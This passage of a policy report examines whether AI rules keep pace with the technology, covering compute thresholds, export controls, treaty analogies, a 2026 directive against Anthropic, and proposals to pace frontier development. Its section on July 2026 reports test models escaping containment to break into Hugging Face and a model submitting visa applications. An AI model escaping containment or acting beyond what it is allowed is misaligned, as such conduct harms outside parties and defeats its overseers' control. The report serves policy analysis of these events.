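| A still weaker chip made for China (H20) | 2024 | Licence required from April 2025, deliveries to resume from July |
| Rented time on chips outside China | October 2022 | Licence required from November 2026 |

A procedure that lets officials tighten a rule quickly also lets them loosen it just as quickly. Caixin Global (2025) reports that Nvidia announced it would resume H20 deliveries after reaching an agreement with the Trump administration. In January 2026 the government also allowed conditional sales of the much stronger H200. In its announcement of the change, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) quoted an official's view that export controls should evolve with technology.

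Renting was the longest-lasting gap. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could use the same chip over the internet, for example in a Malaysian data centre. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, notes that a congressman introduced a bill on this in 2025 and the House passed it. The Bureau of Industry and Security acted in November 2026. Its statement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), cites rapid progress in cloud computing, although companies were already renting out chips over the internet in 2022.

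Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how the rule works. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score in these units is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For the A100, the limit works out as:

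12,000,000 / (312 × 16) ≈ 2,400 chips

Multiplying operations by the number of bits was sensible. Under California's SB 53, a company that switches to less precise arithmetic can report more operations for the same work, but here the lower number of bits largely offsets the increase. The limit will still go out of date. At full speed, 2,400 A100s need about five months to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, after two years the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 17 days.

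The rule took effect on the day of publication, and the public has until January 2027 to comment. In 2023, the bureau's rule on chip-making equipment similarly took effect a month before comments were due, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Interim rules like these shorten the procedure by months, but that could not make up for the four years the government took to decide to act.

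Speed also caused confusion. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, and in May the Trump administration announced in a press release that it would not enforce it. Quartz (2026) explains that this seemed to let Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries buy chips without a licence. A year later the bureau issued guidance that a 2023 licence requirement had applied to them all along. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the guidance did not make data centres stop using chips they had already received without a licence. The administration did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026, after eighteen months of uncertainty.

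### A general ban with lists

A list of banned chemicals has the same weakness as a compute threshold, because a chemist can invent a poison that is not on it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, therefore treats any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is listed, unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and keeps a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The convention's lists, called schedules, determine which chemicals governments must declare and which plants inspectors visit.

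Soviet chemists secretly developed the Novichok family of nerve agents from the 1970s. None was on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, its lists of controlled chemicals, in March 2018, when attackers used one to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. A local woman later died from the same poison. The Convention already banned the agent used in the attack because it was a toxic chemical made to kill people, so the attack could be called a violation without amending the treaty.

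Adding Novichok agents to the schedules took until late 2019, under a procedure that requires no new ratification:

| Step | Time allowed | Novichok agents |
|---|---|---|
| A member proposes a change and the organisation's director evaluates it | 60 days | Proposed October 2018 |
| A council of 41 members decides whether to recommend it | 90 days | January 2019 |
| Any member may object | 90 days | Russia objected |
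| After an objection, all members decide at their next conference | Usually within a year | November 2019 |
| The change binds every member | 180 days after notification | June 2020 |

The general ban applied throughout and made the attack illegal, but the delay still mattered because the ban did little to help anyone find the poison beforehand. Until 2020 the schedules did not require governments to declare Novichok agents, so inspectors had no routine way to look for them, even though Western governments had known since the 1990s that the agents existed.

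An AI law could combine the two in the same way. It could forbid developers to release any model that gives people serious help in causing mass deaths, and use a compute threshold only to decide who must report to the government and submit to tests. A developer that released such a model would then be breaking the law even if it had trained the model with too little compute to reach an outdated threshold.

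A purpose test works better for poisons than for AI models. Someone who makes a nerve agent knows what it is for. A developer usually intends to make a general assistant and may not know what else it can do, so the ban would have to depend on what the developer knew or should have tested for. That standard is vaguer, and courts would settle its meaning only after a case arose. Careful companies would probably spend a lot on lawyers, while a small developer with little to lose might ignore the ban.

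### Tighter limits by vote

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It originally required rich countries to halve their use of the most important ones, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), by the late 1990s. Members can tighten the limits on chemicals the Protocol already covers through an "adjustment", a change made by a vote that binds every member, including those that voted against it. Under most treaties, a stricter limit binds only the countries that ratify it.

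| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Expert panels assess the science, the technology and the costs | At least every four years |
| A member's proposal goes to all the others | At least six months before the meeting |
| Members decide, by two-thirds if they cannot agree, with majorities of both rich and developing countries | Yearly meeting |
| The new limit binds every member | Six months after official notification |

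Members have always managed to agree without voting, though the possibility of a vote presumably discourages a single country from holding out.

In London in June 1990, members of the Montreal Protocol used the adjustment procedure alongside the ordinary amendment procedure. They used an adjustment to replace the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and the new limit bound every member by March 1991. On the same day they amended the Protocol to cover more chemicals, but the amendment required ratification. It took effect in August 1992, more than two years later, and only for countries that had ratified it. In 1992 members used another adjustment to bring the rich countries' CFC phase-out forward to 1996.

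An adjustment under the Montreal Protocol takes at least a year to go from proposal to binding limit. That is surprisingly quick for a treaty with nearly 200 members, and not much slower than an EU delegated act, but it would still be too slow for a compute threshold without some forecasting. The process also worked under easier conditions, because a tonne of CFCs does as much damage now as it did in 1987, so members only had to change the limit, and chemical companies were developing substitutes they could sell.

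### Letting an agency change the number

These cases suggest that if an AI law lets an agency update a compute threshold, it should let the agency lower the threshold as well as raise it, and replace the measure when it stops working. The law should also set a deadline for the agency to decide whether to make an update. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold by delegated act but has no such deadline. California's legislature removed the Attorney General's updating power from SB 53 before passing the bill.

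The agency also needs its own evidence. Commerce officials took their forecasts from computer makers partly because they had no better ones. An AI agency would depend on developers even more, because developers keep the best data on algorithmic efficiency secret. It would need the right to see that data, and staff who can analyse it.

Courts limit how much power lawmakers can hand to agencies. In 2022 the US Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance, and in 2024 it told judges not to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Under these rulings, a power to set a threshold anywhere between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, for stated reasons, would be much safer from legal challenge than a broad power to regulate "dangerous AI", which would be easy to attack. Companies would also know the strictest threshold they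 could face.

Companies need notice too, which makes the threshold less accurate. Suppose the agency sets a new threshold every six months and applies it only to training runs that begin at least six months later. The threshold in force then reflects evidence between six and twelve months old:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Error after six months | Error after twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.7-fold | 3-fold |
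| 10-fold | 3.2-fold | 10-fold |

This seems a reasonable trade-off at the slower rate, but at the faster one the agency would have to shorten the notice or set the threshold according to where it expects the technology to be. Officials did the latter for one limit in the 2006 supercomputer rule, basing it on the chips that manufacturers expected to be making by the end of 2007. But if the forecast is wrong, the agency is in the same position as the officials who believed the forecasts of 2002.

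### Review and expiry clauses

A review clause requires somebody to reconsider a rule by a certain date, while an expiry clause ends the rule on that date unless lawmakers renew it. Reviews often achieve little because lawmakers can ignore the recommended changes, as they can with California's yearly review of SB 53.

An expiry date seems stronger, but the history of American export controls is discouraging. The Export Administration Act, the statute behind the supercomputer limits, had an expiry date that was meant to make Congress reconsider the rules. Congress let the act lapse in 2001 and did not pass a permanent replacement until 2018. In the meantime, presidents used emergency powers to keep the controls in force, renewing a declaration of national emergency every year.

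Developers would also have good reason to block the renewal of an AI safety law, because they would benefit if their duties expired. It would be better to let the exemption for models below a compute threshold expire instead. For example, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP could fall by half every eight months unless the agency published a decision to keep it. At the cautious rate of efficiency gains, the threshold would then keep covering models of roughly the same capability. If the agency did nothing, more and more harmless models would become subject to the duties, and their developers would press the agency to review the threshold.

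### Rules that companies write

A government can also let developers write the detailed rules themselves. California's SB 53 requires each large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework or misleads the public about risk. The California policy report by Bommasani and colleagues called this approach "trust but verify".

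*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind the law. Lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Companies know the most about their models, so the law lets them choose the safeguards but makes them disclose evidence that the state can check and use in later rules.

This solves part of the pacing problem. A company that discovers a new danger can add a test for it within days, which no legislature could do. But it can remove a test just as quickly, and it has up to 30 days afterwards to publish the change and its reasons. The law also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague, because a company that promises more has more promises it could break. The state can verify only what it has the staff and access to check. Ziosi et al. conclude that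 California needs better ways to evaluate models and fuller information about serious incidents.

Voluntary rules without checking have a poor record. Gary Marchant, who favours voluntary rules for fast-moving technologies, described a database of 634 non-binding AI programmes in his article for the Carnegie Council. About two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that the programme did what it promised. He thinks voluntary rules work best when somebody else enforces them indirectly, as leading scientific journals do when they refuse papers on stem cells by researchers who ignore the agreed standards. Insurers or large customers might do the same for AI, but Marchant admits that it is harder to make companies follow guidelines that reduce their profits.

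### Private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, proposes dividing the work of regulation. In a 2019 paper with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, she called the idea regulatory markets. It works in four steps:

1. The government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum acceptable risk of a certain kind of accident.
2. It licenses private organisations that can show their methods achieve this result.
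3. Every AI company covered by the law must choose one of these organisations and obey its requirements.
4. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of any organisation whose clients fall short.

Private regulators can change their tests whenever models change, and competition gives them a reason to find cheaper and better ones. They can also pay engineers more than a government can. The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to grade the securities those banks were selling, and many risky securities received the highest grade.

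Hadfield relies on the fourth step to prevent this. That should work where accidents are fairly common, because the government can compare accident rates among different verifiers' clients. It works badly for rare catastrophes. If a lax verifier raises the yearly chance of a disaster from 0.1% to 1%, its clients will most likely have a clean record for decades, like everyone else's. The government would have to judge the verifiers' methods directly, which requires the expertise it was trying to hire.

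California has moved some way towards this model with SB 813, its framework for independent organisations that assess AI models. An early draft would have given certified developers a defence in injury lawsuits, which critics thought far too generous. De Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* describes a standards commission and a registry of certified auditors, with registration compulsory from January 2029. Private verifiers may update their tests quickly, but the system that licenses them takes years to build. At the cautious rate of efficiency gains, the compute needed for a given ability will fall about tenfold before registration becomes compulsory.

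### Three days in June 2026

The US Commerce Department acted faster than any of these procedures in June 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release. According to HSF Kramer (2026), the order expressly did not create mandatory licensing. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and on 12 June the department ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 or its sister model, Mythos 5.

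Anthropic could not check the nationality of all its users, so it withdrew both models everywhere. It restored them on 1 July, after 19 days. The department had taken a leading AI model off the market three days after its release, though it had needed eleven years to replace a discredited measure of computer speed.

Some kind of emergency power is worth having. An order aimed at a named model needs no compute threshold, so it cannot leave out a model for falling below one, as SB 53 does. If Fable 5 had been about to help criminals shut down hospitals, it is hard to think of another American procedure that would have worked in time.

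Almost no rules governed the government's export controls directive to Anthropic. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises law professor Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no standard for when to use it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the directive. Other developers therefore could not tell which ability had alarmed officials or what Anthropic could have done to avoid the directive.

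The legal basis was also doubtful. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply export law to people who merely use a model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that a model's answers do not exist until somebody asks for them, and that the Commerce Department has said potential access is not a release of technology. The department might have listed the models as controlled items, but the category for such models came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which it had abandoned a year earlier.

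Secrecy makes it hard to rule out bad motives. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, notes that in February the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to allow their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The two sides were still in court when the June order arrived. The order may have been unrelated to that dispute, but outsiders could not check without published reasons.

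Companies also lost much of their ability to plan. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) described the order against Anthropic as a precedent for OpenAI, Google and Meta, as the largest AI startups were preparing to go public. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that two weeks after the order, OpenAI confirmed it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to customers vetted by the government. The Center for American Progress describes the result as licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. A company that expects a similar order will probably agree to whatever officials ask in private, so the public will see even less.

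### A quick order that has to expire

American drug law is better designed for emergencies. Chemists who sell illegal drugs often alter a molecule slightly so that it is no longer on the banned list. Since 1984 the Drug Enforcement Administration has been able to ban a new substance temporarily on 30 days' public notice if it finds an imminent danger. The ban now lasts two years and can be extended for a third. It then lapses unless officials have completed the full procedure for a permanent ban, which includes a scientific review and public comments.

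An AI version would have to act faster, because anyone can copy a model's answers, or its weights if they leak, in far less than 30 days. The order could take effect at once and lapse after a month unless the government had published the standard it applied and persuaded a judge that the model failed it. The government could legitimately keep some evidence secret, since an exact description of what a model can do might help people misuse it, but the judge could see that evidence in private. Expiry is much safer here than in a general safety law, because the officials who must defend the order to keep it in force also have the evidence.

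A one-month limit would not have shortened the June order, because Anthropic had its models back after 19 days. Publishing the standard would have made more difference, because OpenAI could then have tested GPT-5.6 against it before release instead of negotiating with officials who had never publicly stated their criteria.

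## Did the AI incidents of July 2026 produce rules in time?

In July 2026, two AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face reported a breach in mid-July, and on 21 July OpenAI said its own unreleased models had caused it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). General news outlets had reported the story by the next day, including ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes soon afterwards.

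By 5 December, 137 days after OpenAI's statement, the July 2026 incidents had led to a voluntary accord, a federal task force, proposed amendments and a long list of recommendations, but apparently no new binding rule for AI developers. The incidents are a fairly clean test of whether AI governance can adapt after a crisis, because the company responsible admitted the facts and nobody had to argue about whether such incidents were possible.

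### The responses

| Date (2026) | Response | Status | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Members of Congress introduce the FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Probably already under way |
| 2 August | The European Commission can enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models | Binding | Already under way |
| 3–4 August | The White House discusses testing before release with four companies | Voluntary | Already under way |
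| 21 August | OpenAI asks California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation | Proposed | The July incident |
| 24 August | A congressman seeks containment rules in the FRONTIER Act | Proposed | The July incident |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its findings and planned safeguards | Voluntary | The July incident |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord | Voluntary | The run of incidents |
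| By 13 October | A federal task force tells companies to report and fix rogue behaviour | Voluntary, since no new rule backs it | A later Anthropic incident |
| Before 18 November | California's governor tells state agencies to speed up two new laws on AI auditing | Binding on the agencies | Laws already under way, order prompted by the incidents |
| 18 November | California publishes recommendations for a stronger law | Proposed | The run of incidents and fear of recursive self-improvement |
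| 19 November | Sponsors outline a revised FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Partly fear of recursive self-improvement |
| 3 December | The Accord's signatories agree on dates | Voluntary | Follows from the Accord |

Only the European and Californian entries are binding, and legislators had started on both long before July. The Commission's enforcement powers began twelve days after OpenAI's statement, but the timing was a coincidence because legislators had set the date two years earlier. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, as Stan reported at the time. If legislators had waited for an incident like this one before writing the rules, they would probably still be drafting them.

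Legislators introduced California's two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, as bills in 2025. AB 1405 creates the state's registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. According to the Governor of California, the executive order told agencies to fast-track both laws and asked a group of experts how the state could shut down dangerous models. The order does not require developers to do anything.

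In Congress, the incident mostly led to amendments to an existing bill. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat from Virginia, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models. Congress had not passed the bill by early December.

The White House was already working on a voluntary arrangement, which the president had ordered on 2 June. Goryachev writes in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026) that officials reviewed it with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August, and that the threshold for testing is classified. If that is right, officials could revise the threshold quickly, but the public could not tell whether they had, or which models it covered.

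OpenAI responded faster than any government. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published 36 days after the company's first statement, describes the causes of the incident and steps to improve security and monitoring. These steps may well matter more for safety in the short run than anything done in Washington, but they apply only to OpenAI, which can drop them.

### The White House Accord

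On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his administration's name for AI) with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a single page that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

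The administration intended this. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The Accord mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it "a start", whereas David Sacks wrote that the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety and seemed to consider the matter largely settled.

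The Accord had no timetable until 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* gives the dates that the White House announced:

| Deadline | What the companies promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place |
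| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance |

The promises are fairly concrete for a voluntary agreement, and an auditor could check whether a company has kept them. But each company chooses its own auditor, and the minimum standards are internal. The Accord seems to set no penalty for missing a deadline. The companies may comply anyway, since in June the government took Anthropic's best model off the market after only three days of deliberation. The threat of similar action works only as long as officials care about the Accord, and the public has no way to ensure that they do.

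The administration also created a task force to decide what to do next. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reports that the president announced it on 4 October under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Within about ten days, it warned companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, adds that a defence official is to build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October. Until there is a rule, companies cannot know when a notification counts as delayed.

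### Did the lessons still fit?

The lesson drawn from an incident can go out of date, just as a compute threshold can. The lesson of July seemed clear on 21 August, when OpenAI asked for SB 53, a law it had opposed, to cover frontier models during training and evaluation. The law had not required anyone to report the break-in, and Constantin notes that OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would have to watch for conduct that could get past another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

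This definition matched the July incident, perhaps too closely. Less than eight weeks later, a different kind of incident prompted the task force's warning. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, cites a State Department spokesman who said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. A model can submit a form on a government website without bypassing a security control or revealing secrets. If California had adopted OpenAI's wording in August, the rule would probably not have covered this incident.

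The part of OpenAI's request that covered models before release looks much better in hindsight. The models in both incidents were still being tested, so a law that applied only from release would not have covered either incident. In December, the Accord's signatories chose broader language, promising controls so that "models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This wording covers both a break-in and a visa application, but it is vague enough that a company could argue about what it had expected.

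The Accord's weakness is that it covers only six American companies. If models with downloadable weights stay six to seven months behind the leaders in cybersecurity, then by late January or February 2027 anyone will be able to download a model about as good at hacking as the best public models of July 2026. The unreleased models that broke into Hugging Face may have been better than those, in which case matching them would take longer. Even so, the six companies' minimum controls are due just as this ability begins to reach developers and users who haven't signed the Accord.

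The FRONTIER Act's July text covers companies whether or not they agree, but it applies only above a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. When a congressman asked for containment rules in August, Anthropic was already training capable models below that threshold, though the public didn't learn this until December. Containment rules that used the Act's definition would have covered only some of the models that needed containing.

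By November, lawmakers' attention had shifted to recursive self-improvement. METR's report on the speed of research at Anthropic had appeared, and both California's recommendations and the revised FRONTIER Act dealt with the subject. It was sensible to respond to newer evidence, but California had not yet changed SB 53 to require reports of break-ins during testing. Its experts were now proposing that modest change as one item among many in a much larger law, although a small amendment is normally easier to pass alone.

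### Compared with the Cuban missile crisis

The Cuban missile crisis lasted from 16 to 28 October 1962. The American, Soviet and British governments signed the partial test ban treaty on 5 August 1963, just under ten months after the crisis began, and it entered into force that October. The same interval from crisis to signing, counted from 21 July 2026, ends in May 2027.

It is therefore too early to say that governments have responded more slowly to the AI incidents than to the Cuban missile crisis. In mid-March 1963, the American and Soviet governments had not signed anything either and were still arguing over how many inspections a test ban would need. That was as long after the missile crisis as 5 December was after OpenAI's statement.

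The Cuban missile crisis also gave leaders a reason to finish treaty talks that were already under way. The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 could now fill the role of those talks, since each already has a text, sponsors and known objections.

The ten months did little to make the test ban outdated, however, because the treaty prohibited explosions in certain places, whatever the design of the weapon. Some AI rules would also remain relevant as the technology changes. A duty to report any model that enters a computer system without the system owner's permission would mean the same in May 2027 as in July 2026, whereas a compute threshold chosen in July 2026 would be several times too high by May 2027.

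The missile crisis also frightened the people who had to sign the treaty far more than the AI incidents have frightened anyone in Washington. Kennedy and Khrushchev both believed they had come close to a war that would kill tens of millions of people, while the break-in at Hugging Face embarrassed a company. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks lobbying Congress or the administration for a drastic response is worthwhile only if something roughly ten times as severe happens within six months.

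### Should lawmakers wait for evidence?

Critics usually underestimate the case for waiting. Statutes are hard to repeal, and some companies come to depend on them after hiring staff and building procedures around them. Legislators who write early also have to guess what the danger will look like. SB 53's drafters guessed that a loss of control would matter only if it killed or injured someone, and the first famous case did neither. The EU's legislators had to rework their draft when ChatGPT appeared. Someone who had urged both to wait could reasonably claim to have been right.

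Rules written hastily during an incident may be no better, as OpenAI's definition shows. On this view, the task force has chosen the responsible course, and nobody will be worse off if the government spends a few months learning what the risks are. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on AI risk, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. The 120-day period ends on 12 February 2027.

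The reply is that evidence about a fast-changing technology arrives too late to use. Lawmakers could wait for accident statistics before regulating car safety because cars changed little from year to year and each accident killed a few people at most. With AI, the models that an inquiry studies may be two versions old by the time it reports. If the danger is a catastrophe, there may be no decisive evidence until it happens.

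In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues call this choice an "evidence dilemma", and they see SB 53 as a way out because it gathers evidence for later rules. A mistaken reporting duty takes up some of a company's staff time and can be dropped later, but a mistaken licensing system might keep useful products off the market for years. It therefore makes sense to demand much less evidence before requiring reports than before requiring licenses.

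Passing a law to gather evidence is a good answer in principle, but SB 53 failed its most important test so far. It was meant to ensure that California is told about serious AI incidents, yet the state learned about this one from the companies' public statements. Legislators who pass such a law also still have to guess in advance which evidence will matter, which is a smaller version of the same dilemma. They can make the guess easier by asking for too much, but a developer that had to report every unauthorised action by a model, however harmless, would send the state many trivial cases along with the few that matter.

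Some of the evidence also existed before July. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Constantin writes that the models had been misbehaving for months before they reached Hugging Face. People who wanted evidence before making rules could have had it in the spring if any law had required OpenAI to hand it over. Waiting for evidence is reasonable only if the evidence reaches the people waiting, and at present it mostly reaches them after something has gone wrong in public.

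OpenAI's proposed amendment would only partly fix this. It would require developers to watch models during training, but it defines incidents as involving harm to a third party. A model that repeatedly escaped its restrictions inside OpenAI, without touching another company's data, might still not count. Lawmakers would most want warnings of this kind, because they come before anyone outside the company has been harmed.

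### How fast can an alarmed legislature move?

People who favour waiting can also argue that a legislature will act quickly once it has to. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, insist that Congress "*can* move fast when it wants to", and they quote the journalist Kelsey Piper, who thinks AI researchers have given up on legislation too soon. They give no example from the past, but the financial crisis of 2008 provides a good one:

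| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 September 2008 | The investment bank Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy |
| 20 September | The Treasury sends Congress a three-page request for $700 billion |
| 29 September | The House of Representatives rejects the bill, and share prices fall sharply |
| 1 October | The Senate passes a much longer version |
| 3 October | The House passes it and President Bush signs the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act |
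| 14 October | The Treasury announces that it will buy shares in banks |
| 21 July 2010 | President Obama signs the Dodd-Frank Act, which sets new rules for banks |

Congress passed an enormous and unpopular law 18 days after Lehman failed, so Hashim and colleagues are right that a crisis can produce a law quickly. The law also let the Treasury correct a mistake without going back to Congress. The Treasury had planned to buy bad mortgage investments from the banks, but within two weeks it decided that buying shares in the banks would work better. It could switch because the act let it buy any financial instrument it judged necessary for stability. Congress also put an end date on this power.

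AI legislation has only some of the conditions that made that speed possible. Treasury officials had sketched a rescue plan in April 2008, five months before they needed it, and sponsors of AI bills have done similar work. But in 2008 the damage was also visible every day in the stock market, and the fall in share prices after the first vote helped change members' minds. The rescue also offered banks money. Congress took 22 months to pass the Dodd-Frank Act, which placed new duties on banks, and agencies then spent years writing the detailed rules. A law that places unwanted duties on AI companies is much more like Dodd-Frank than like the rescue.

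Hashim and colleagues accept that counting on Congress would be risky. They look instead to California, where governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature from January on the November recommendations, and they think a law could pass early in 2027. They may be right, but Jurkovic, who also looks to California, thinks avoiding catastrophe may require action within six to twelve months, or between May and November 2027. An ordinary bill would take effect too late for that, so supporters would need two-thirds of both houses to pass one that takes effect sooner.

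| If AI rules took as long as | They would arrive in | By then, the compute needed for July's abilities would have fallen (3-fold yearly gain) | (10-fold yearly gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank rescue (18 days) | August 2026 | 1.1-fold | 1.1-fold |
| The test ban (10 months) | May 2027 | 2.5-fold | 6.8-fold |
| An ordinary California bill passed in 2027 (17 months) | January 2028 | 4.9-fold | 28-fold |
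| The Dodd-Frank Act (22 months) | May 2028 | 7.5-fold | 68-fold |

It is already too late to match the fastest of these, but lawmakers could still act as quickly as the test ban was agreed. By then, several times as many developers might be able to afford a model like the ones that broke into Hugging Face. If so, a rule covering only the companies that had such models in July would miss many of the developers that have them.

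The bank rescue suggests a way to act faster next time. Congress or California could pass the powers in advance, for use only after a defined event, such as a model causing serious damage outside its developer's systems. Officials could then respond to an emergency without waiting for a vote, and legislators could debate the limits on those powers calmly beforehand. The statistician Nate Silver, whom Hashim and colleagues also quote, expects opinion to shift very rapidly after a major AI disruption to something like banking or aviation. If he is right, legislators will pass whatever text is ready that week, so its quality will depend on the work they do before then.

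## Could AI development be slowed to the pace of rule-making?

If legislatures can't write rules faster, companies could develop AI more slowly. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI said its models had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,100 AI company employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Its central request was for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*).

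The letter asked for the means to slow AI development, but not for a slowdown yet. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, and that opponents therefore accuse supporters of wanting things they don't want. Dean Ball, who signed the letter, wrote that he and most signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate" (quoted by Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*).

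In September, Dario Amodei took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of misaligned models might do with greater abilities. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the danger from the weaker models of the time. He believes that with today's models, "even an extra year or two" of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

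### Waiting before using a new model

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei still rejects a pause but outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general.

Under the speed limit, a company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the abilities of future models. A government agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself. It has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to work on security and alignment.

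The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how long these measures would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the six-week delay would postpone them by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and the training run can presumably use what the company learns in the meantime.

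The waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again to each new AI model. The effect is still modest, since researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026) give this explanation in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, after running the same group's forecasting model themselves. They find that Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 37 days.

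Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day offer to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The comparison is fair to the offer's direct effect. Lifland judges the offer less harshly, partly because the trial lets a company practise the technique before a law requires it.

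### Moving compute away from research

The AI Futures Project prefers to limit how much computing power goes into making models more capable. Dean and Larsen describe a scheme with five steps:

1. A company logs every job on its chips.
2. AI tools and staff sort the jobs. Anything that makes models more capable counts as capabilities research, even if it also helps safety.
3. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities research.
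4. An outside auditor checks the figures.
5. The company keeps capabilities research below a fixed share of its compute and gives the rest to customers and safety work.

Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the figures as part of the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, so that a company could be penalized for reporting false ones. In their invented example, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%.

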